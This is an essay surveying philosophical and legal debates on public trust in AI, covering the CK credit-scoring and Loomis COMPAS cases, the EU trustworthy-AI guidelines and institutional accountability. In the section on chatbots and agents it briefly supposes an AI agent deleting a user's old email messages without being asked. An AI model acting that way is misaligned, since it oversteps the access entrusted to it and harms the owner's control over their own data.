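# Public Trust in AI: Institutions, Virtue, Professional Codes and Trust Calibration

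## How public trust in AI became a question for ethicists

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is ordinary people's trust in the computer systems that score, sort and advise them, and in the companies and public bodies behind those systems. Philosophers, computer scientists and governments have argued since the late 2010s about what would make that trust deserved. Much of the argument concerns people who never chose to deal with an AI system.

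An Austrian woman known in court papers as CK applied for a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator turned her down because an automated assessment, produced by the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had found her credit standing insufficient. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the case. Dun & Bradstreet argued that the logic of its system was a trade secret. An Austrian court found that the firm had broken EU data protection law by failing to give her meaningful information about that logic, and CK then had to go back to court to enforce the finding. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the firm had to explain, in terms she could follow, which personal data the system had used and how. Handing over the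 algorithm would not be enough. If a firm pleads trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sentenced him had a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending by comparing a defendant with a group of people with similar histories. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, would not disclose how the program weighs its factors. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence. The justices reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his record in the report, and could dispute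 the scores, even though he could not see how the program calculated the scores from the answers. The sentencing judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, so the scores may not have affected it. But a defence expert testified that the judge knew little more about the program than Loomis did, and did not know which state's population it had compared him with.

### What the words mean

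To trust is to be willing to depend on someone or something while exposed to harm if it fails. Philosophers dispute what more it takes. Reliance is thinner: a person acts on the expectation that someone or something will perform, and attaches no moral expectation to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry *Trust*, takes the example of an alarm clock. A clock that fails to ring disappoints its owner, but it has not betrayed anyone, and for the philosopher Annette Baier the possibility of betrayal is what sets trust apart. (Whether an AI system is more like the clock or more like a friend who promised to call is a dispute of its own.)

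Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make a person or thing deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts them. Trust is an attitude of those who depend on that person or thing, and it often doesn't match their trustworthiness, as when many people admire a swindler. Trust can also be based on good evidence and still be undeserved, so a claim that the public would be "right" to trust AI may mean that people have good evidence that AI is trustworthy, or that it actually is. The phone operator, for example, may have had sound reasons to rely on Dun & Bradstreet's ratings in general and still have been wrong about CK.

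Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, distinguish relying on a technology from trusting whoever supplies it. People who use a system can do both at once, or one without the other, as when an employee uses software at work from a company they distrust. Duenser and Douglas hold that although a system may cause a decision, its developers are ethically responsible for it.

Public trust is the trust of ordinary people whom AI affects, often without their choosing or noticing it. Knowles and Richards (2021) distinguish it from consumer trust in *The Sanction of Authority*, writing that "the general public are not users of AI; they are subject to AI." Shoppers who distrust a gadget can refuse to buy it, and if enough of them do, the maker loses sales. But Dun & Bradstreet's customer was the phone operator, not CK, so her distrust had no consequences for the firm until she took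 legal action. Chatbots have since given many people a direct choice about using AI, but they have no such choice about the systems that banks, employers and courts use on them.

Some people now decide when such trust is deserved as part of their jobs. Professional ethicists are employed to do ethical analysis, and may work for a university, a professional body, a government or a company. Douglas works at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Shannon Vallor held a chair in philosophy at Santa Clara University in California when she wrote her influential account of public trust. The employer matters because an ethicist at a technology company may have to judge the products that fund their salary.

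### Vallor's argument

Vallor (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Trust*, wrote for the readers of her university's magazine, and the four-page essay moves quickly from examples to recommendations. Laid out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems help to decide who gets bail, a loan, a job or a course of treatment, and such decisions govern how well people's lives go.
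2. The people whom a decision affects cannot find out how the system reached it, and often its programmers cannot either. The most that anyone can check is the system's record over many cases.
3. A system with a good record will still sometimes go badly wrong, and a system that learns from human data may repeat human prejudice.
4. Rejecting AI outright would mean giving up too much, such as a possible cure for Alzheimer's disease or better responses to famine.
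5. AI does not run without people, who choose where to use it and how to manage its risks. Every decision made with its help therefore remains a human responsibility.
6. Where people must depend on something they cannot check, their trust is deserved only if those responsible for it are trustworthy.
7. So the people and institutions that build and use AI must earn the public's trust.

Vallor never states premise 6, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

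Premise 2 is true of CK and of Loomis, but not for the reason Vallor stresses. She has in mind neural networks, whose numerical weights nobody can read as a set of rules. Commercial secrecy stood in the way of CK and Loomis, and a court can lift that, as the 2025 judgment partly does. But an explanation would not let CK verify the firm's ratings. She may learn which of her data counted against her, but not how well the ratings predict who pays their bills. Finding that out takes a study of thousands of customers. New York's criminal justice agency ran a study of that kind on COMPAS and judged its accuracy satisfactory; Wisconsin, as its Supreme Court noted, had not yet completed one for its own population. A body with data and staff can therefore check such systems, which helps Vallor's case because it moves the question from the individual to the institution.

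Vallor quotes the saying "trust, but verify" and asks whether we can still trust when we cannot verify. In one sense we clearly can, since patients trust surgeons without following the operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people who monitor someone closely enough no longer trust that person at all. Trust normally involves being unable to check, so people need some other basis for it, which is given in premise 6.

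That premise is the most open to challenge, because some philosophers hold that to trust someone is simply to judge the risk of depending on them low enough. On their view, a long and good statistical record would be enough, and the merits of the company behind the system would matter only as evidence of how the system will behave. Vallor has an answer in premise 3. The system will get some cases wrong, and its average accuracy doesn't help a defendant whom it falsely labels as dangerous. He needs someone who will hear his complaint and can correct the mistake. This answer works well for courts and credit, but it is weaker for something like a weather forecast, where a good record may be all that anyone wants.

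Premise 5 has a different kind of gap. The moral claim that someone ought to answer for every decision is hard to deny, but in practice often no one does. The phone operator relied on the rating firm, and the rating firm pleaded secrecy. In Wisconsin, the company, the corrections department and the judge all contributed to how the scores reached the courtroom. Vallor complicates this in her last sentence, where she writes that the tool is "always the responsibility of the one who trusts it". That fits a judge or an employer who adopts a scoring program, but she can hardly mean the person it scores.

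### Her three measures

Vallor first asks companies for a sincere public conscience and a matching internal culture, supported by incentives. She compares AI to nuclear reactors and airliners, where nobody tolerates contempt for public safety in pursuit of profit. The comparison is apt, but it also shows how strong those incentives must be, because regulators in both industries can ground the aircraft or shut the plant.

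She wants the public to question AI more and to take part in overseeing it. She lists what a patient, a hiring manager or a juror should ask: what a tool is for and how people commonly misuse it, how bias could have entered its data, what errors it tends to make, who audits it, and how someone can contest a result before an independent human. The Wisconsin justices had already required similar information for judges. Every report with COMPAS scores must now include a warning that the method is secret, no study has validated the tool on a Wisconsin population, some studies raise the question whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and such tools need constant re-checking. Those written warnings go to judges, and a person in CK's position may still not know that there is a system to ask about.

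Her remaining measure is for institutions that come to rely heavily on AI, such as hospitals and schools, to arrange their work so that people keep exercising judgment and taking responsibility. She does not think a human signature at the end of the process is enough, because judgment is a skill and people lose skills they do not use. This view comes from her wider theory of virtue, which holds that good character forms through practice.

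Vallor describes the AI of 2017, which was very fast at "specific, well-defined tasks" but had no general understanding of the world. By late 2026 a single general-purpose model can write software, prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians and hold a persuasive conversation, and more than a billion people use AI. Such models also work as agents, often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. None of her premises depends on AI being narrow, but her practical advice partly does. The question "what is this tool for?" had a short answer for COMPAS but is harder to answer briefly for a general-purpose model, and an agent that works through a long task leaves fewer natural points at which a person has to use judgment.

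### "Trustworthy AI" becomes a policy term

Two years after the essay, "trustworthy" became an official term in Europe. On 8 April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory panel, presented the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). According to CSER, a Cambridge research centre whose co-founder sat on the panel, its 52 members came from technology companies, non-governmental organisations and universities. A draft in December 2018 had drawn more than 500 comments.

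The group defined trustworthy AI by three conditions. It should be lawful, it should respect ethical principles and values, and it should be robust, both technically and in its social setting. Seven requirements spell this out:

- Human agency and oversight: the system leaves people able to make informed decisions, and humans supervise it.
- Technical robustness and safety: it is secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
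- Privacy and data governance: it protects personal data, and its operators look after the quality of the data and control access to them.
- Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system, know its limits, and can get an explanation suited to them.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: it avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities, and its makers involve those whom it affects.
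- Societal and environmental well-being: it benefits everyone, future generations included, and does not damage the environment.
- Accountability: auditors can examine the data, algorithms and design process, and people can obtain redress.

CK would have welcomed most of this, especially the last item. But the guidelines apply the word "trustworthy" to AI systems, whereas Vallor had asked people and institutions to be worthy of trust. Several of the requirements are really duties of the people in charge, since a credit-scoring program cannot supervise itself or compensate anyone.

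The group also had to say how to tell whether a system met the standard. It tested a draft checklist with volunteers between June and December 2019 and published the final version in July 2020. The checklist is a self-assessment for developers and for organisations that use AI, so the parties that want to be trusted fill it in themselves. CK won her explanation under data protection law, which binds companies whether or not they have completed a checklist.

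The phrase spread anyway. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) cite similar frameworks from IBM, Ericsson and Microsoft, and complain that such frameworks list properties without giving an underlying reason for including some and not others.

### What the essay leaves open

Vallor barely separates trusting AI from trusting the people behind it, and does not say whether a machine is the kind of thing anyone can trust. She wants institutions to earn trust, but it is unclear how someone like CK, who will probably never meet an auditor, could tell that they had. She also asks companies for conscience, and a sceptical manager could fairly ask what conscience adds once there are rules and penalties. Doctors and lawyers have written codes and licences to support their claim to be trusted, but it is far from obvious that codes change what people do, or that a licence would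 suit AI engineers.

Other questions are factual, and philosophers cannot settle them alone. Well-placed trust should rise and fall with a system's reliability, and psychologists can measure whether people's trust does. Pollsters can ask people whom they trust, and with what. Companies and governments that want people to adopt AI also talk a great deal about trust, so someone has to ask what purpose this talk serves.

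## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

A patient is worried about a mole, so her clinic photographs it. A program trained on images of skin classifies it as harmless, and her doctor accepts the result and sends her home. A year later she learns that the mole was a melanoma. Philosophers disagree about whether the program could have broken her trust or was only a tool that she and her doctor relied on.

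The patient is invented, but such programs exist. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) report in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* that the programs match and often beat their human counterparts in tests, although some do significantly worse on dark skin.

### Goodwill, commitment and prediction

Moral philosophers had written little about trust before Annette Baier's 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust*. *Trust and Antitrust* argues that trusting people differs from merely relying on them because it involves relying on their goodwill. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down, since he did not keep his habits for their sake. Baier first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will",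 or to a lack of good will. People often trust someone and rely on them at the same time. A customer relies on the shopkeeper's wish for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and also trusts the shopkeeper not to want customers hurt.

The patient can trust her doctor in this sense. She expects the doctor to look carefully at the screen because her health is at stake, and a doctor who barely glances at it betrays her. The program bears her neither good will nor ill will, so she can only rely on it. The company that sold it is in the same position as the shopkeeper, since she may rely on its fear of lawsuits and also trust it a little.

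Trust may not require goodwill, even when we trust doctors. The philosopher Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient can trust a doctor simply for being professional, and most theorists have since dropped Baier's emphasis on goodwill, according to Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*. Katherine Hawley replaced goodwill with commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch to work, so that someone else can eat the leftovers. If the colleague brings less one day, the other person has no grounds for complaint. But if the two have got used to planning their lunches together, the colleague has taken on a commitment and owes an apology.

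For Hawley, trusting people to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to keep it. Distrusting them means believing that they have the commitment but not relying on them to keep it. *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment*, from the University of St Andrews, gives the example of a doctor who suggests another treatment instead of opioids. The doctor never committed to supplying opioids and so does not deserve distrust for not supplying them, but would deserve it for neglecting the patient's health.

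On Hawley's view, it does not matter whether the doctor using the skin program cares about the patient, because the commitment comes with the job. The program has made no promise, but the company that advertised its accuracy and the clinic that chose it have. Simion and Kelp reject the idea that the program's design commits it to finding tumours, because a program whose designers had left out the most common tumours would then miss them and still meet all its commitments.

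The rational account, already raised as a challenge to Vallor's argument, treats trust as only a prediction about what someone or something will do. On this view, the patient trusts the program if she thinks it is accurate enough to depend on, which is close to what engineers measure when they study trust. The philosopher Paul Faulkner accepts this as one kind of trust, which he calls predictive, and says that someone who trusts in this way can be disappointed but not betrayed. He distinguishes it from a thicker kind, in which one person thinks another ought to do what they are relied on to do, and expects them to do it for that reason. Critics of the rational account object that it lets people trust a machine as readily as a person.

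### Ryan's case for "reliable AI"

Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues against the European Commission's expert group, which asked in its guidelines for trust in the technology itself as well as in the people and organisations around it. The group conceded that machines are not usually called trustworthy. Zanotti and colleagues report that one of its members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, described the idea of trustworthy machines as "conceptual nonsense".

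Ryan names five conditions for trust and asks which of them AI can meet. He calls theories like Baier's affective, and he calls a theory normative if it defines trust as expecting people to do what they ought to do. The table applies his conditions to the patient and her clinic's program.

| Condition | Rational account | Affective account | Normative account | Can AI meet it, for Ryan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
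| She is confident that the program will find a cancer | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| She believes it competent to do so | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| She is vulnerable if it fails | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| She may feel betrayed if it fails | Not required | Required | Required | No |
| It acts from the right motive | Any motive will do | Goodwill towards her | A commitment to its relationship with her | No |

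The argument depends on the last two rows. A broken lift or a dog that tears up the couch can disappoint people, but Ryan thinks neither can betray them. He borrows a harder case from the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur that will not drive through a red light when his wife needs to get to hospital quickly. Tavani feels let down, but grants that accusing the robot of betrayal would be unfair because its software left it no other choice.

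The affective account requires the trusted party to be motivated by the thought that someone is counting on it. Ryan holds that a system without feelings cannot care about anything, however well it imitates concern. The normative account requires someone who understands what others expect and can fairly be blamed for failing them, and a program does not qualify. That leaves the rational account, which AI satisfies completely.

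Ryan finally denies that the rational account describes trust at all. In an example he takes from Nancy Potter, a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour, so on the rational account they trust him, which seems absurd. They only rely on him. Ryan concludes that people should speak of "reliable AI" and keep "trustworthy" for the organisations that use AI and the individuals who work there.

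The example of the employer will not persuade anyone who already thinks of trust as prediction, because they can say that the women trust him to behave while the law is enforced and distrust him otherwise. Ryan has a better argument about evidence, which he draws from O'Neill. Two competent engineers with the same test results should agree on how reliable a program is, but two people who know the same facts about an old enemy may reasonably differ on whether to trust him to keep a peace treaty. This suggests that trust is more than a forecast, but it does not show that a machine could never be trusted.

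Ryan's claim about feelings has held up less well than his claim about blame. He limited the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, because general AI was still speculative in 2020. He also described machine emotion as a pre-defined, programmed response. But current language models learn to produce their replies in training, without anyone programming each one, and the replies often surprise their developers. This does not give the models feelings, but anyone who says they have none now needs an argument that does not rely on their responses being programmed.

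### Accountability in place of trust

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier in *AI & Global Governance* (Bryson, 2018), which defines trust as a relationship between peers in which one believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do. Bryson argues that nobody can trust AI because it is a set of techniques for developing software, not a peer. This definition is too narrow, since patients can trust their surgeons without being their peers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes Baier's view that a theory of trust should not require abilities that a small child lacks.

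Bryson also makes a practical argument that does not depend on how trust is defined. She argues that nobody should have to trust an AI system, because engineers can build it so that people know how likely it is to do its task, and only that task. She says companies should keep records that make it possible to identify the humans responsible when a system causes damage. These records should show who wrote which code, when and why, which data and software libraries were used, and how the company tested the system and monitored it afterwards. Companies should be liable for the damage unless they can prove that they took this care.

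Bryson disputes the common objection that learning systems are too complex to hold to account. She points out that banks and governments consist of humans, who also learn and act on their own, and whose brains are far harder to inspect than any software. Societies have still held these institutions accountable for centuries. She adds that after every fatal crash of a driverless car up to 2018, the public knew within a week what the car had sensed and why it had acted as it did.

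Logs like these would help the patient, since they might show that the company had trained its program almost entirely on pale skin or had never tested it on skin like hers. But she is unlikely to read them herself, so she must depend on an auditor or a court to read them properly. CK, too, had to depend on the courts in the dispute over her credit score. With accountability, people need to trust whoever keeps and checks the records rather than the machine. Accountability is also harder to secure for a general-purpose model, which has no single task to keep to.

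### Obligations without feelings

Simion and Kelp tried to supply a reason they found missing from official lists of what makes AI trustworthy. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and they argue that a thing can have obligations because it has a function. A heart ought to pump blood, for example, even though it has no feelings. Artefacts can get functions in two ways. A knife has the design function of cutting because its designer meant it to cut. It also has the etiological function of cutting because knives have cut well for people in the past, which helps to explain why knives still exist. Where the two kinds of function conflict, the etiological function takes priority. A scanner that cannot recognise common tumours is therefore untrustworthy even if it works exactly as its designers planned, because scanners of that kind still exist only because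 they have found tumours.

This fits the patient's case quite well. A pattern of missed melanomas on dark skin would make the program untrustworthy, but a single missed melanoma would not, since even a strong disposition sometimes fails.

Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, accepts the account for diagnostic systems and agrees that machines can have obligations of this thin sort, but sees a difficulty with other systems. A scanner's function is to represent something accurately, whereas YouTube's recommender exists to keep people watching and so earn advertising revenue, and researchers have linked it to the spread of conspiracy videos. If every function creates obligations of the relevant kind, the recommender is highly trustworthy, because it is very good at keeping people watching. Simion and Kelp could count only functions that aim at accuracy. The recommender would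 then rightly fail to count as trustworthy, but so would AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind program that writes useful code and doesn't seem to deserve that verdict.

Simion and Kelp might reply that a function has to benefit the people it affects, not only the company. CK's case makes this reply awkward. They think a credit-scoring system ought to be explainable, so that people can learn how to improve their scores. Yet Dun & Bradstreet found customers for its ratings while keeping their logic secret. Lenders buy scores to avoid bad debts, and explaining the scores to the people rated played no obvious part in keeping the system in use. If a system's function comes from its success with customers, that function does little to protect people who are not customers.

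Something can also fail to meet this kind of obligation without betraying anyone. A heart that stops, for example, has failed to do what hearts ought to do, but it has not wronged anyone. Ryan could therefore accept the whole theory as an account of reliability rather than trust.

### A separate kind of trust for machines

Zanotti and colleagues propose two ideas of trust with a common core, rather than a single idea that covers both people and machines. They reach this view by asking what purpose the term "trustworthy AI" is supposed to serve. A skin scanner may do very well in testing and still fail patients from a group missing from the test data. It may also be impossible to reconstruct how the scanner reached a diagnosis, and nobody may have decided how much its output should determine treatment. Zanotti and colleagues argue that "reliable" does not cover all of this, and the European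 guidelines used "trustworthy" to combine accuracy with fairness, transparency and human oversight.

The common core involves risk. Someone who climbs a rickety ladder while a colleague holds it cannot be sure the colleague will hold on, but the colleague's moral obligation not to let go gives the climber some assurance beyond their record of holding ladders. Fairness and transparency are meant to give the patient similar assurance about the scanner. Zanotti and colleagues do not extend this to lifts and thermostats, because AI systems act more independently and less predictably, often in matters as serious as medicine or sentencing.

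The comparison with the ladder is not quite right, because the colleague can recognise the obligation and answer for ignoring it. A scanner is fair because people chose the images with care and compared its error rates across skin tones, so any assurance comes from those people. Ryan would say that the patient relies on a fair scanner and trusts the people who made it fair. Zanotti and colleagues could call this a quarrel about words. They admit that the debate quickly turns into "a clash of intuitions", because the two sides do not agree on which relationships count as trust. If it is a quarrel about words, the choice of word should depend on what it leads people to do.

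### Institutions, dogs and climbing ropes

People say they trust their bank, their government and their dog, so it may seem arbitrary to exclude computers. Karen Jones, a philosopher who developed Baier's view, held that people can trust only things with wills, but she counted firms and government bodies among them and left room for artificial agents. Hawley doubted that talk of trusting groups means anything more than relying on them. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, concedes that Hawley's arguments put the burden of proof on those who disagree, and tries to meet it using the idea of commitment.

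Even if people trust institutions and animals, they may not be able to trust machines in the same way. Trust helps people cope with being vulnerable, and for that they need someone who can respond to being trusted. Jones later described a trustworthy person as one who treats other people's reliance on them as a reason to act. A guide dog arguably does something similar, although Ryan, citing the ruined couch, is more doubtful about dogs. A hospital can do much more, such as hear a complaint, retrain its staff or replace a scanner. The scanner itself gives the same output whether an image shows a frightened patient's mole or comes from a test file.

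C. Thi Nguyen argues that people can trust things that cannot respond to them. To trust something, in this sense, is to rely on it with a settled disposition not to question it. Climbers trust a rope when they stop asking whether it will hold. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground at every step but does not trust it, because they test it first. When the ground gives way under a person who trusted it, the shock is sharper than disappointment, because they had made the ground part of how they think and act. Nguyen compares this to feeling betrayed by one's own shaking hands or failing memory. Nguyen does not suggest blaming the rope, and offers this as one form of trust alongside the trust people have in one another.

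The philosopher Sanford Goldberg proposes that the anger may really be meant for the manufacturer. Nguyen answers that a climber with an old rope wants to know about that particular rope, after the use and abuse it has been through, and is not wondering about the manufacturer's intentions. The makers of machine learning systems often do not understand what they have made.

Nguyen's view describes the doctor better than the patient. A doctor who compares the scanner's results with biopsies for a year and then stops comparing has come to trust it in this sense. Such trust is useful because nobody has time to question everything, but it also lets errors go unnoticed. The view describes what trusting is like but does not explain when a scanner deserves trust. It does not fit CK at all, since she never used the system that scored her.

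### Trusting the whole arrangement

In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, Purves, Sturm and Madock argue that an AI system is trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts of the decision, and gives the public evidence of both. Their theory covers only decisions about whether someone qualifies for a benefit or a harm, such as a loan or a longer prison sentence, and by "AI" they mean a complex system spread across an institution.

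*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) gives a medical example. NarxCare, which is widely used in the United States, scores patients on how likely they are to misuse pain medication, and the score can affect whether a doctor believes what a patient says. A patient might score badly because several specialists prescribed painkillers after an accident. The software may have no way to take that into account, but the clinic's staff can if they have the time and the authority to overrule the score.

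Purves and colleagues thus avoid asking whether software has feelings, and they explain why fairness and transparency matter to the people a decision affects. On their account, though, the software is only a minor part of what people trust. Ryan says that eBay's users rely on the website and its algorithms but trust the company, and he could say the same of NarxCare and the clinic. His distinction is more useful to a patient with a complaint, because she needs to know which part of the arrangement failed.

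### Chatbots and agents

Most of these arguments are about scanners and scoring programs. Chatbots can hold a conversation, which changes at least how people feel about them. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that workers rarely see an industrial machine as a social partner, but conversation encourages users to see a chatbot as one. They feel less self-conscious than they would with a person and share more. The paper concludes that trust in chatbots is often higher, quicker to form and less well matched to performance than trust in industrial automation. *Lighthouse* (2026), which describes a chatbot for exploring civil rights archives, also warns that people who treat chatbots as human can misplace their trust, and holds that the underlying models have no intent.

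If this is right, many users now regard chatbots with something like the attitude Baier described, including a readiness to feel betrayed. That does not make the attitude appropriate. Ryan would call it misplaced trust, and his warning about treating machines as people matters more for chatbots than it did for credit scores.

His argument is harder to apply to chatbots, however, because they do respond, at least outwardly, to being counted on. If a user tells a chatbot that a decision tonight depends on its answer, the answer may well be more cautious. A theory of trust cannot settle whether the model has treated the user's dependence as a reason or has only produced the words that tend to follow such a remark, because that is a question about minds. Hawley's account faces a different problem, because a chatbot can write "I promise", and it is unclear who, if anyone, has then made a promise.

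AI agents fit a part of Baier's account that scanners do not. She analysed trust as entrusting, in which one person puts something valuable in another's care and leaves the other some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple, thinking it would look better, has acted in an untrustworthy way, however well-meaning. Someone who gives an agent access to a mailbox entrusts something to it in much the same way, and an agent that deletes old messages without being asked has misused its discretion as the babysitter did, which a scanner cannot do because it has none. But the parents can demand an explanation from the babysitter and refuse to pay, whereas the mailbox's owner can get an explanation of sorts from the agent and must seek any compensation from someone else.

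### Who answers for the missed melanoma

Ryan's main practical worry is that calling machines trustworthy lets the people behind them escape responsibility. Ryan rejects Andreas Matthias's 2004 argument that when a machine learns and acts on its own, nobody has enough control over it to take responsibility for what it does. In Ryan's view, a carmaker whose self-driving car crashes because of faulty software cannot blame the car's autonomy, and if liability makes companies slower and more careful, that is a good thing.

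Bryson gave another reason never to blame the machine. Legal penalties deter people because people suffer when they lose money, status or liberty, and she saw no way to build a system that penalties would deter in the same way. Making AI a legal person would therefore create "the ultimate shell company", behind which the people responsible could hide.

Zanotti and colleagues reply that stretching the word "reliable" to include fairness and respect for people is no safer. Engineers might then treat ethics as one more design requirement, which would also take responsibility away from humans. This is a fair point, but engineers can treat "trustworthy" the same way, especially when they work from a checklist for trustworthy AI. The law can assign duties without settling the matter. The Court of Justice of the European Union required Dun & Bradstreet to explain its scoring without first deciding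 whether a scoring system can be trusted.

In the patient's case, both sides would look for people to hold responsible. The company may have trained the program on too few images of skin like hers, the clinic may have bought it without checking, or the doctor may have ignored a good reason to order a biopsy. Durán and Pozzi raise the more difficult possibility that a system can meet a sound standard of reliability and still misdiagnose one patient. Perhaps nobody was careless. If she merely relied on the program, she can say only that she was unlucky. But if she trusted the clinic, she can still expect someone there to explain what happened, find out whether other patients are at risk, and help her get treatment quickly.

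## How institutions earn public trust on behalf of AI

The patient with the missed melanoma may decide to trust her clinic rather than its scanner, but she then has to work out whether the clinic deserves that trust. She cannot test the scanner or read the emails in which the clinic decided to buy it. Most people are in this position with most institutions, and philosophers and sociologists studied the problem long before anyone applied it to AI.

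### Trustworthiness before trust

Onora O'Neill thinks public debate about trust is wrong to start with how to increase it. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture, she argues that trust is valuable to the people who give it only if they place it well. Her example is Bernard Madoff, the American financier who stole his investors' money. She later wrote that it would have been good if people had trusted Madoff less, and better if he had been more trustworthy. *Accountable Institutions, Trustworthy Cultures* (O'Neill, 2017) therefore calls it foolish to assume that we should generally try to "restore trust". People should try to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the rest, which requires judging whether a particular person or body is honest, competent and reliable in a particular matter.

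It is hard to judge whether strangers are trustworthy, especially as untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. Shoppers who know little about computers can still choose one using indirect evidence, such as the brand and the guarantee. Audits, inspections and registers of interests can supply indirect evidence on a larger scale. According to O'Neill, these systems of accountability should give institutions a reason to behave well, by exposing and penalising bad conduct, and give outsiders evidence they can use without being experts.

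An accountability system can support trustworthy conduct without helping the public judge who is trustworthy. Doctors have to give patients long consent forms that many cannot follow. The doctors may be trustworthy, but patients learn nothing about that by signing. By contrast, anyone can read school league tables, but the tables treat exam marks in all subjects as equivalent, which many people doubt. More accountability can also make conduct worse. A midwife told an inquiry into maternity services in England and Wales that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby.

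In 2009, O'Neill found it striking that polls showed trust falling over decades of stricter accountability. By 2017 she doubted that the polls showed a fall, partly because few of them had asked the same questions for long enough. Her main argument does not depend on the trend, because it concerns what evidence accountability gives people for deciding whom to trust.

### Why people cannot judge AI systems one by one

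Knowles and Richards take up the same problem for AI. Much research on trust in AI borrows a model from workplace studies. In that model, one colleague judges another's ability, benevolence and integrity, decides whether to risk depending on them, acts on the decision, and revises the judgement based on what happens.

Knowles and Richards find that an ordinary member of the public cannot judge AI systems, because she lacks the expertise, there are too many of them, and she often does not know that one is there. She cannot weigh the risk of depending on them if she does not know what could go wrong, and she cannot act on her decision because she has no way to opt out. CK, for instance, had no chance to assess Dun & Bradstreet's scoring before a phone company refused her a contract because of it.

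Knowles and Richards conclude that the public can relate to AI only as a whole, which they call "AI-as-an-institution". The term refers to the rules that AI companies have to follow and the people and powers that enforce them, rather than to the companies themselves. Similarly, diners trust restaurant kitchens they haven't inspected because they assume that an inspector would close a filthy one. On this view, when people see harmful AI in use, they are seeing a failure of regulation as well as a failure by a company.

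Knowles and Richards' argument does not cover people who choose a chatbot and form an opinion of it from daily use. They also claim that people distrust AI mainly because they sense that safeguards are missing, and hardly at all because they don't understand the technology. They offer no survey evidence for this, though pollsters can test whether trust in institutions carries over to AI.

### Signs, norms and power

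The British sociologist Anthony Giddens asked how people in modern societies trust what he called abstract systems, such as medicine, when they know hardly anyone who runs them. Knowles and Richards borrow his answer, which is that three structures hold such a system together: signification, legitimation and domination. Domination here means only that some people control resources and have authority over others.

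| Structure | In medicine | In AI | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared signs (signification) | A white coat marks out a doctor | A certificate, or an agreed measure of fairness | People read the same sign in different ways |
| Norms backed by sanctions (legitimation) | A doctor who abuses patients loses the right to practise | Regulators withdraw harmful systems and say why | Companies break the rules and nobody punishes them |
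| Power to enforce (domination) | A medical board can demand a doctor's records | Auditors can inspect a system and enforce what they find | Inspectors lack the skill or the legal authority |

Standards, audits and certification have to work together. A certificate is meaningful only if an auditor can refuse to grant it, and a refusal is fair only if it follows a known standard. Knowles and Richards add that people trust a system more when its own checks restrain the powerful than when it relies on their kindness.

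In 2021 they found that AI had many statements of principle but little else. Laws against discrimination already applied to AI, but few people went to court because few could tell that a program had discriminated against them. When members of the US Congress questioned Facebook in public, they appeared to know too little about the technology to regulate it.

Signs are the easiest of the three to counterfeit. Anyone can wear a white coat or display a "trustworthy AI" badge, which is why Knowles and Richards object to companies certifying themselves. Sanctions can fail less visibly. If a company treated a small yearly fine as a running cost, the public would see a regulator at work while the company carried on as before.

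### Who represents the system

People encounter a regulatory system through its representatives, such as a doctor, an inspector or a minister on television, and judge the system by how these representatives behave. Sociologists call this behaviour facework, a term Erving Goffman coined for what people do to live up to the image they present. A doctor who tells a patient about a mistake, and adds that the hospital's rules require a report on it, shows the patient that the rules exist and that staff follow them.

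AI's representatives include AI companies and their employees, legislators and regulators. Knowles and Richards think these representatives build trust when they announce that they have found and withdrawn a harmful system, or explain what an auditor looks for. They think representatives damage trust when they hide failures or make grand promises about what AI will do. Knowles and Richards also advise representatives to stress that AI's intelligence is confined to very specific contexts, but this is false of the general-purpose models of 2026 and would now mislead the public.

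Facework can also fail when a representative is good at reassuring people but has no rules to back up the reassurance. Companies are the most visible representatives of AI and also the party that most needs watching. Knowles and Richards recognize part of this difficulty when they note that nobody can point to rules that do not yet exist.

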